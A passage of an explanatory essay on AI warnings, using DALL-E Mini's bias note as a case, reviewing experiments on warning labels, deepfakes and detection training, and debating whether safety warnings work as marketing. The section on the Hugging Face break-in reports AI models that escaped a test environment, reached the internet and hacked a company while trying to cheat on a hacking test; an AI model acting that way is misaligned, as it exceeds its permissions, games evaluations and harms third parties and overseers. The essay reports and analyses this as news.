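With made-up but fairly generous odds of 70% at every step, only 24% of visitors would act on the warning.

Many visitors probably noticed the note on DALL-E Mini's page, since it sat directly below the generator and they often had to wait for their pictures. The wording was harder to understand, because "exacerbate societal biases" is a phrase for people who already know the debate. Relevance was a bigger obstacle, because someone who wanted a picture of Yoda robbing a liquor store had no reason to think that a sentence about minority groups concerned him. The note also proposed no action, so even a worried visitor had to work out what to do.

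Still, a warning takes almost no effort to add. The page had more than 200,000 visitors a day, so a warning that led one in a hundred to choose a different prompt or reconsider posting an image would have affected over 2,000 people daily. This is a decent reason to include a good warning, though it doesn't justify relying on one.

A warning can only help people who don't already know what it tells them. A teacher who types "nurse" for a worksheet may not realise that the model will leave out men. But someone who asks for a racist caricature or plans to post a fake as a real photograph learns nothing from a warning. The developers' decision to warn about stereotypes was therefore more sensible than it looks, because stereotyping is the harm people are most likely to do by accident.

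### Tests with chatbots

The largest recent experiment on AI warnings deals with flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study with 2,610 people in its analysis. Each participant had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a quarrel from their own life. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified.

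One group saw no warning. The other three saw a banner that stayed above the chat throughout. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The mild banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger ones lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made them slightly less likely to want to use it again. But participants' belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, which could be chance, and their willingness to apologise or make amends hardly changed.

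The paper's title slightly overstates its results. For the strongest banner, the 95% confidence interval for the change in people's belief that they were right runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one on trust. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat an effect as negligible only if the whole interval stayed below 0.15 in the helpful direction. Only two of their six comparisons clearly meet that rule, and both are about making amends. The warnings may therefore have influenced people's judgement, but any effect was small, even with a banner that described the exact problem and stayed on the screen throughout.

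Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested more specific warnings in everyday use. They gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension in which a second AI model checked each answer for problems such as invented facts or flattery. The extension recorded its findings without showing them for the first week, then displayed them under the answers in the second week, with the suspicious passage highlighted.

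Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. But the logs showed no statistically significant increase in how often users challenged the chatbot, checked a fact or asked for a source. They did so after 8.7% of the flagged answers in the first week, and after 10.8% when they could see the flags. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, but requests for sources fell.

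These results may even overstate how well the tool works, because participants could earn up to $40 extra for rating the warnings and so had an unusual reason to look at them. On the other hand, the study was small and had no separate group that went without warnings for both weeks. As a side effect, some users relaxed when no warning appeared, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged".

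Todkar's own experiment is weaker evidence. Todkar, who is still at school, had 52 people rate short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI, which gave 378 responses. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.26 when it was in the banner, and the differences were not significant. But they also gave a rating of 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so people evidently can't report very well on what has influenced them.

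The study's subtitle refers to disclaimers that "create overconfidence", but the evidence for this is mainly written comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The effect is possible, and it could apply to a page that admits its faults as frankly as Dayma's did, but a study of 52 people can't establish it.

All of this evidence is indirect for DALL-E Mini. A chatbot's flattery affects the person who reads the warning, while a cruel or misleading picture mostly harms somebody else. Flattery is also pleasant and personal, which makes it hard for a warning to counteract. A person making a joke about Snoopy has less at stake and might readily discard an offensive picture. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would show the note to half of the visitors and compare what the two halves typed and posted.

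### Tests with deepfake videos

Experiments with fake videos come closer to the subject, but they test warnings on viewers rather than users. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. For the first two, they made a video in which a fictional local official seems to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. They filmed one version with an actor and made another by swapping in a different man's face. A control version had noise over the incriminating words.

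In the second experiment, some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, while others read a specific warning that the video itself "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). People who saw the control version averaged −0.29.

| Average rating of guilt | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
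|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake video | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Clark and Lewandowsky stress that the deepfake went on influencing people who knew it was fake. That is true, since 0.62 is well above −0.29. But the specific warning also removed about 63% of the video's effect, far more than any banner achieved with the flattering chatbot. A viewer has no personal stake in whether an invented official took a bribe, and the warning made a plain factual claim about the video.

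The bottom row of the table shows that both warnings also made people less inclined to believe a genuine confession. The general warning lowered ratings of guilt without making people any more likely to think that the video was fake. Perhaps they became less sure of everything, or perhaps they guessed what the experimenters wanted. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule out that the fictional set-up affected the answers, and each group had only 34 to 48 people.

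*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a larger experiment with about 1,000 participants, found a similar gap between recognising a fake and disregarding it. A warning accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in participants' judgements of how fake a video was, but only about 6% in their judgements of how reliable it was.

General warnings are a poor way to help people pick out a fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) showed people five videos, one of them a deepfake, and told some participants that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% of those participants picked out the deepfake and nothing else. Nearly half said more than one video was fake, so the warning may have made them suspicious of all the videos.

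### Labels for the people who see the pictures

Dayma's note was meant for people making pictures and stayed on the demo page, so it could not help viewers in the way that the specific deepfake warning did. A label travels with the picture, so it can inform people who come across it later even if the maker would rather deceive them. In June 2022 the grid of nine smeared pictures was a kind of accidental label, since anyone who had seen a few would recognise the source, but cropping out a single picture removed that clue.

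European Union lawmakers have concentrated on labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and *You Talkin' to Me*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that it covers chatbots and other interactive AI, synthetic content and deepfakes. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by another law firm, Goodwin, explains that the duties apply whether or not a system is in the Act's "high-risk" category, whose own rules the EU has postponed to December 2027.

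For an image generator, the main duty falls on the provider, the company or person who offers the system. The provider must mark the generated pictures in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the European Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

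A machine-readable mark is a signal for software, such as a hidden pattern in the pixels or a record attached to the file. Someone scrolling past the picture sees no sign of it unless the social network checks for the mark and displays a notice.

The Act requires disclosure to viewers only for deepfakes, and this duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation using the system. In the wording Clark and Lewandowsky quote, deployers "shall disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as most people who made memes with DALL-E Mini did. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, points out that pictures published before August 2026 don't need labels retroactively.

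If Dayma launched the same demo in the EU today, he would have to build a hidden mark into every picture. Article 50 would not require his note about stereotypes, because the article is about whether people know that something is artificial. Labeling an all-male grid of CEOs as machine-made does not make it less skewed.

Labels also don't help a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual picture. FEDIL reports that the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act go beyond disclosure and prohibit AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with a grace period that ended on 2 December.

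## The argument that safety warnings work as advertising

Some critics of the AI companies suspect that safety warnings make people want the product, though researchers mostly study whether warnings make people more careful. When OpenAI and Google described their image generators as too risky for the public in 2022, people could easily take that as a sign that the generators were very good. If the critics are right, the labs' caution was partly publicity, and a sterner warning on DALL-E Mini's page might have attracted visitors instead of making them more careful.

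### From a warning to a sale

The argument starts with a developer announcing a model and calling it dangerous. Journalists report the danger, which makes a better story than a test score. Readers conclude that the model must be powerful, because a weak model couldn't do much harm. That belief then leads some customers to ask for access, some investors to put in money, or some politicians to ask the company for advice.

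The inference from danger to power can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a reader thinks that 20% of newly announced models are powerful, and that developers attach a danger warning to 60% of powerful models but only 20% of weak ones. After seeing a warning, the reader should put the chance that the model is powerful at

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

These numbers are made up, but they show how a warning can double a reader's estimate without anyone lying. The effect could also wear off. If developers of weak models start issuing warnings as often as developers of strong ones, a warning no longer helps the reader tell the two apart, and the estimate drops back to 20%.

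Whether a safety warning works as advertising depends largely on what it warns about. A warning that an image generator could fool voters with fake photographs implies that its images are convincing, while a warning that it draws every CEO as a white man only points out a fault. Dayma's note dealt only with bias, so it gave nobody a reason to think more highly of his model.

Critics disagree about what the companies gain. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several supposed benefits of talking about human extinction: it encourages investment, gives executives more influence over policy, and draws attention away from awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. Media companies benefit too, because dramatic stories attract readers, so a newspaper has its own reasons to print the warning, whatever the developer intended.

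*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), an analysis of the language of news articles, found that warnings took up a much larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining what they meant, which leaves readers free to imagine almost any capability. But these changes followed the launch of a chatbot that anyone could use, so they don't show that warnings created the interest.

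### Motive and effect

People who call a warning "marketing" may mean that the developer issued it to get attention, or that it brought in attention and money, whatever the motive. Either claim can be true without the other, since a developer can profit from a sincere warning or lose customers over a cynical one.

The claims about motive and effect also need different evidence. An internal memo about how to get into the newspapers would help establish a motive. Establishing an effect would require an experiment or sales figures that nothing else explains. Neither kind of evidence would settle whether the danger is real.

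*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack proper empirical or theoretical support. By that definition, a well-supported warning isn't hype, even if it brings in business. Thais also describes a financial incentive that works against the publicity argument, since researchers who need quick returns on investment have reason to exaggerate how new their work is and play down safety concerns.

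### GPT-2 and the headlines of 2019

The charge became prominent on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and withheld the full version. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote the next day that most academics who worked on language models were hostile. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype.

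Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, disputed the claim that GPT-2 wasn't news. It was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, but every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it, and he thought the public should discuss what it could do. On whether OpenAI should release it, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at Caltech, led the more serious criticism on Twitter and accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, another machine learning researcher, recounted the exchange in a blog post that Zeus News reproduced. Lipton expected any of dozens of labs to produce a similar model within a month or two, so he didn't see what withholding this one achieved. He thought both sides were probably partly right. OpenAI's staff often talked about misuse and might have been alarmed by the fake articles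 their model wrote, but the company also had a history of getting publicity for immature work by stressing its safety aspects.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. The email was partly about GPT-2 and partly about the ethics of releasing models in general. The headlines were much stronger than OpenAI's own statement. WIRED's was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, wrote that the company was worried about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" but was "not sure that it is the right decision today" to withhold the model. OpenAI later said that it had not been sure GPT-2 was safe, but did not know it to be dangerous.

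Much of the exaggeration happened in newsrooms, but OpenAI had chosen whom to tell first. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researchers he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of general risks. Without the model or a detailed analysis, outsiders couldn't tell how worried to be. This complaint is fair whatever OpenAI's motive. If a developer shows a model to reporters but not to the people best able to check the danger, the public can't tell its warning from an advertisement.

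In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe set out the publicity theory more carefully than most of its supporters. According to the theory, OpenAI knew that journalists would cover its research more if they could write that AI was dangerous. The resulting stories would make OpenAI better known and its safety work seem more valuable. Lowe added that OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, so fame could bring in donations.

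Lowe said outsiders couldn't know OpenAI's motive. He had interned at OpenAI in 2017, knew many of the people involved, and found it easy to believe they were sincere. He also argued that the dangers deserved serious attention even if greed was OpenAI's main motive.

The headlines show that the press reported the warning, but nobody in the 2019 dispute measured whether it made readers more impressed with GPT-2. OpenAI had also published samples of GPT-2's writing, including a coherent news story about English-speaking unicorns. Lowe was shocked by that story, and Howard's acquaintances may have been reacting to the writing rather than to the danger.

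### Critics who inflate the product

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued that critics can advertise a company's product by accepting its inflated claims and adding that the results will be terrible. He called this "criti-hype." Vice, introducing a podcast with Vinsel, said that people warn a technology could ruin us all when they're selling something.

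In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the idea that Meta has built a "mind-control ray" that can make people buy almost anything. A critic may mean this as an accusation, but an investor would see such power as a good reason to buy shares in an advertising company.

Most of DALL-E Mini's critics avoided advertising the tool in this way. A warning that it would flood the internet with convincing political fakes would have made it seem more capable than it was. Journalists instead made the model look stupid by typing "CEO" and publishing the results, and TIME used the same test to show how much the technology still needed to improve.

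The stronger criticism that June was about how the labs presented their own work. TIME noted that OpenAI and Google publicly hyped the tools they were restricting. Dayma thought they did this because big companies had to show that they were at the forefront. Bender told TIME that the labs should "cut it out with the hype" and be clear about what they had built. She was objecting to inflated descriptions of AI, shortly after a Google engineer had claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. A lab could meet her demand and still warn people, as long as the warning accurately described what the model could do.

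The Algorithmic Bridge's *DALL·E Mini Won* called OpenAI's restricted preview of DALL-E 2 "an amazing PR stunt". OpenAI had shown off the model's pictures on Twitter for weeks while keeping nearly everyone out. But the article defended the restriction, at least compared with carelessly opening a model whose harms nobody had properly studied. Its account also suggests that DALL-E 2's publicity came mostly from the pictures, since people could see from dozens of spectacular images that the model was powerful without reading a safety notice.

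### Altman and the bomb shelter

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same charge against Anthropic, saying it was using fear to market Claude Mythos. Anthropic had announced that the model could find security flaws in software, and offered it only to selected organisations. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

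On a podcast, Sam Altman compared using safety warnings as advertising to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million, provided you pick them as a customer. He called it "incredible marketing". He also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it. But he conceded that "some of it's real" and that there would be legitimate safety concerns.

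Altman had a clear interest in saying this. That month, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, compared with the $25 billion OpenAI had last reported, and that both companies might soon go public. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and rule by a small elite. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this description a caricature.

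Altman had also been issuing such warnings for a decade. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Casey Newton, Platformer's editor, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, used this record to argue that AI companies had helped create the public alarm they now complained about.

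Altman may still be right. As a competitor, he may be quick to see how Anthropic's sales pitch works, but his word is poor evidence of the company's motives. Anthropic's $30 billion in revenue doesn't show that fear increases sales either, because it came from a business the company had built before it announced Mythos.

By 30 April OpenAI was restricting a similar product. AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* reported Altman's announcement that GPT-5.5 Cyber would go first to "critical cyber defenders". The decision would make sense if OpenAI had concluded that tools of this kind really were dangerous, but also if it had noticed that restricted access was good business.

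Restricted access can also be valuable in itself. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how the two companies had begun to influence which security firms could use the most advanced tools and so gain an advantage over their competitors. A customer might pay well for that access even if the warnings didn't frighten them. Altman's bomb shelter combines fear with an exclusive offer, and sales figures alone couldn't show which of the two attracted customers.

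### The break-in at Hugging Face

Another version of the argument arose in July 2026 over Hugging Face, the company that had hosted DALL-E Mini. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on an internal test of their hacking skills. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most powerful public model, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model.

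Some people on social media dismissed the affair as a marketing stunt. Newton called this "ridiculous" in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for several days, and law enforcement was involved. In *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, Weiß (2026) quoted a commenter who pointed out that a staged attack would mean Hugging Face had lied to the police.

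The timing is also hard to explain as a stunt. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* noted that Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Hugging Face described an attack driven from start to finish by an autonomous AI system, so the central fact was public before OpenAI could present it favorably.

More careful critics accepted that the attack was real but objected to how OpenAI announced it. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that the disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He thought the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in running models with reduced safeguards in a badly sealed environment. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it blamed the model instead of the company. Heather Ceylan, head of information security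 at the software company Box, found the presentation "a little too clean" because both companies came out looking good.

Newton's reply is less decisive against this criticism. He acknowledged that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but doubted that the benefit could outweigh the risk of a model nobody could control. That is a reason to think OpenAI didn't want the break-in, but once it had happened, the company still had an incentive to describe it as favourably as it could. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened*, reported growing calls from others in the industry for OpenAI to disclose more.

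The incident also created business risks for OpenAI. The company's safety framework classifies a model as a "critical" risk if it can find and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to stop developing any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Newton asked whether this model qualified and got no answer. Within days, two members of Congress had introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

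Some of the publicity went to OpenAI's competitors. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese model, because safeguards kept the leading American models from doing the analysis. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. A reader of that week's news could well have concluded that OpenAI's models were powerful and still chosen a competitor's.

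### What a warning costs the company that gives it

The usual reply to the publicity argument, that companies lose money on products they don't sell, has some force, but the loss may be small. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, on the day OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, Altman hoped to launch it as a product that summer. Restricting access for a few months can cost a company little if it needs the time to finish the product and people are queuing for it. But surges in Dayma's traffic showed that some people waiting for DALL-E 2 went to DALL-E Mini during those months.

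Anthropic's losses in 2026 look more serious. In June, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that Fable, a model in the Mythos class, had been off the market for a week. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that by 23 June Anthropic was fighting export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI could go ahead with an update to its own security model. It isn't clear how far Anthropic's warnings contributed to its trouble with the government, but a company that describes its product as a potential weapon has to expect that officials may treat it as one.

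Warnings can also backfire as a way to gain political influence. Stratechery's *Hugging Face*, a collection of business analysis, dismisses a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the development of the most advanced AI as mostly an attempt at political control. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues more broadly that the people who sell AI deliberately cultivate alarm about it. Yet alarmed voters may ask for rules that the companies don't want. Newton cited a survey in which a majority thought AI was advancing too quickly, and listed several laws that OpenAI had lobbied against or tried to weaken. Klingebiel thought OpenAI's announcement was clever storytelling, but believed that such talk had helped provoke the protests against data centres.

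Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found no evidence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that talk of extinction had led to investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made more people worry. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so this defence also comes partly from an interested party. The explanation is still plausible, because investors could try ChatGPT for themselves.

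Others defend the sincerity of the people giving the warnings. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) points out that Elon Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics accused him of raising the alarm for commercial gain. A donation is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but it answers only the charge about motive. Musk's companies could have benefited from his warnings even if he believed them.

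A warning can be both accurate and profitable. If Mythos found the flaws Anthropic described, a bank had good reason to worry about them and to want the tool that found them. When Altman appeared on the podcast, Neowin wrote that outsiders couldn't yet verify what Mythos could do. The break-in at Hugging Face gave them much better evidence about models of this kind, because the company that reported the damage wasn't selling the model.

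### What DALL-E Mini's popularity can show

DALL-E Mini attracted a mass audience without any suggestion that its pictures could deceive anyone, while DALL-E 2 came with serious warnings and had far fewer users. This shows that a model can become hugely popular without claims that it is dangerous. It doesn't prove that such claims have no effect, because the two generators differed in too many other ways.

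The biggest difference was that anyone could use DALL-E Mini for free, while OpenAI made people join a waiting list for DALL-E 2. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how many people wanted each one. DALL-E Mini was also funny. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, DALL-E 2 was almost too good for jokes, whereas DALL-E Mini's humour came partly from its inability to do better. Each meme advertised the tool to everyone who saw it.

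Free access can't fully explain DALL-E Mini's popularity either. The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out that many other open generators existed and none had become as popular. It partly credited the borrowed name, and found many people on Twitter and Reddit who confused DALL-E Mini with DALL-E 2.

That confusion between the two tools makes comparing them even less useful. If OpenAI's warnings made DALL-E 2 seem more exciting, they may also have drawn people to DALL-E Mini, which was free and had nearly the same name, even though it had hardly any warning of its own. The surges in traffic after the announcements of DALL-E 2 and Imagen are consistent with this, but the pictures in those announcements could just as easily have caused them.

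The worry about advertising was a weak reason for Dayma to keep the note short. People who read it had already found the page, so a longer warning about misuse would have worked as publicity only if journalists had reported it. If the warning had also described the smeared faces, it would not have made the model sound impressive.

### Experiments on danger and perceived power

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether calling a model dangerous makes people think it is more capable or want it more, though several have tested related questions.

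The nearest study is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading passages written to resemble real public discussion. Describing AI in human terms had only modest effects, but a text warning of AI's dangers changed people's perceptions substantially, and they then described AI systems in more human terms. That fits the advertising argument, but someone can describe a system as if it were a person without thinking it works well or wanting to buy it.

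A short description can also change what people think a model is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people either watched a video presenting chatbots as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that chatbots had capacities such as intentions and memory, and a second study with 604 people confirmed the result.

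*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits. Participants remained much more concerned about the present harms. This counts against the idea that companies can use talk of extinction to make the public forget about bias. However, the experiments measured concern rather than admiration, so they did not test whether warnings work as advertising.

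In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of boasting about a model directly. Each of 162 people read a web page about one of six language models, then used that model. The page described it accurately, as a better model or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the understated one. After three tasks, both groups had more realistic views, but a gap remained. The description did not affect the quality of people's work.

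So first impressions can survive actual use, and the publicity argument depends on this. The description made little difference to whether the model met people's expectations when they used an image generator to reproduce a picture. It made the most difference when they invented humorous acronyms. Perhaps people judge a picture by looking at it, whatever the web page has told them. But everyone did the picture task first and the acronym task last, so the order could also explain the difference.

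Warnings on other products can occasionally backfire. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* reports that a health label attributed to a highly credible source increased sales, but only among people who paid by credit card at a hospital's emergency department machine. One proposed explanation is that customers resented being told what to eat. If so, the snack became more attractive because it seemed forbidden, without customers learning anything about its quality. An AI warning might work the same way, but an effect confined to one machine and one method of payment could easily be chance.

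A version of Morabito and colleagues' experiment could settle the question. Researchers would give everyone the same image generator but assign them at random to one of four introductory pages:

| Page | What it tells people |
|---|---|
| Plain | The generator makes pictures from descriptions |
| Capability | It makes pictures that people mistake for photographs |
| Danger | It makes pictures that people mistake for photographs, and could be used to deceive the public |
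| Bias | It makes pictures from descriptions, and may reproduce stereotypes |

Participants would rate the generator's ability before and after using it. They would also get a small sum of real money to keep or spend on more pictures from this generator or a competitor, because spending money is better evidence of demand than a rating.

The important comparison is between the capability page and the danger page. Readers of both learn that the pictures look real, so any difference between the two groups must come from the warning. If readers of the danger page spent more, that would directly support the publicity argument. If they spent the same, a developer could get just as much publicity by boasting about the generator's capabilities. If they rated the generator more highly but spent less, the warning would have impressed them without helping to sell the generator.

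The experiment would have to be fairly large. Each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% level. The gap in perceived intelligence that Morabito and colleagues found before use was 0.66 standard deviations, so detecting it would take only about 37 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take 400 per group, or 1,600 for all four pages. Telling half of the participants that they must join a waiting list would show whether exclusivity attracts people more than fear does, but comparing the pages separately under each condition would then take twice as many participants.

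## What the public gains from trying a model itself

Dayma's demo let people try an image generator instead of only reading about one, and supporters of broad access think this was worth some risk. They argue that people who use a generator learn what the technology can do and become warier of pictures, and that a large crowd discovers abilities and faults that the developers miss. They also argue that free access brings the benefits to people without money or connections, and that a few companies have less power over the technology when everyone has it.

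### Two lessons from a blurry picture

According to *When machine learning meets surrealist art meets Reddit, you get DALL-E mini* (2022), an NPR story published by Texas Public Radio, Dayma thought open access showed people how fast AI was advancing and how it could spread misinformation. James Betker, who had written a free program that imitates voices, thought so too. But Betker no longer wanted to develop his own program because he feared people would use it to fake politicians' statements or court evidence. Ziv Epstein, a researcher at MIT, said that when people create things with AI, it "kind of inoculates them, maybe, against misinformation".

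Bender told TIME she hoped that generators like DALL-E Mini might teach the public about the limits of AI, because their pictures looked so weird and glitchy.

Both lessons were true in June 2022, but Bender's didn't stay true for long. The rule that AI can't draw faces worked for DALL-E Mini but already failed for DALL-E 2. Soon afterwards, the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. A person who relied on smeared faces to spot fakes would then have trusted a realistic one because its faces weren't smeared. Dayma's lesson lasts longer because it is about how quickly the pictures improve.

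### Whether people who use generators recognise fakes

Using an image generator may make people better at recognising generated pictures. In *Human vs. AI*, Moeßner and Adel (2024) showed each of 200 people, most of them recruited at a university, 20 photographs and 40 pictures from two image generators. On average, participants recognised about 80% of the generated pictures and 90% of the photographs. People who sometimes or regularly made pictures with AI recognised more of the generated ones than people who had never done so.

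This may only mean that people who are interested in AI pictures both make them and read about their faults. The participants chose how much to use generators, so the study can't separate the two explanations. People who had tried a generator just once also scored much like those who never had, so if most of DALL-E Mini's visitors came for a joke or two, they may have learned little. Moeßner and Adel also cite two earlier studies in which experience made no statistically significant difference. Average accuracy in those studies was 49% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

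Results vary this much partly because some pictures are much harder to identify than others. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately made the test hard by mixing real photographs with the most convincing portraits he had generated with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. In 233 sessions of 20 pictures each, 165 people were right 54% of the time. Most had heard of the test through personal and professional contacts, so they probably knew more about AI than the average person.

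Repeating the test hardly improved accuracy, which averaged 53.3% in people's first session and 53.8% over all sessions. With only 68 repeat sessions, though, some learning could have gone undetected. Anything people had learned from DALL-E Mini's smeared eyes would have been little use in this test, because the pictures no longer had that fault.

### Lessons, games and practice

Experiments that randomly assign people to training avoid self-selection. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) recruited 1,200 Americans and compared five kinds of short training with no training. Everyone then judged ten generated pictures and five photographs.

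| Training | Generated pictures recognised | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% |
| Written tips on common errors | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| The same tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| A game of finding the error | 65.7% | 81.4% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| An explanation of how generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% |

Only the two sets of tips produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy on generated pictures. The game used the same tips and pictures as the illustrated version, but gave players 30 seconds to click on each error and awarded points. Players may have looked for the errors and skipped the text. In the practice rounds, people judged ten pictures and learned after each one whether they had been right, but they did no better afterward than people with no training. The experiment could reliably detect only accuracy differences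 of about 7 points or more, so the game may have helped a little.

Even the illustrated tips helped less than their 13-point gain on generated pictures suggests, because the group that saw them also recognised fewer of the real photographs. Averaged over both kinds of picture, its accuracy was only 4.5 points above the untrained group's. Geissler and colleagues say that none of the training made people more sceptical of real photographs, but their test of this was inconclusive. Two weeks later, the illustrated-tips group's lead on generated pictures had shrunk to 5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

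The game also made people less willing to share the generated pictures they had recognised, as did the illustrated tips and an explanation of how generators work. So people can become more careful without getting better at judging pictures, which is closer to what Dayma and Epstein had in mind. The reluctance to share had also gone after two weeks.

Practice seems to work better with text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and had to say which was which. Many started with wrong ideas about AI writing, such as how stiff its style would be. Those who got feedback on their answer after each pair learned to tell the texts apart.

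Someone playing with DALL-E Mini gets no such correction, because they already know that every picture is generated and never have to guess. The page also shows no real photographs for comparison.

A proper lesson can help even professionals. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute talk that pointed out telltale errors in 50 generated pictures, and then judged 40 new ones. Half the analysts saw the two sets of 40 in the opposite order.

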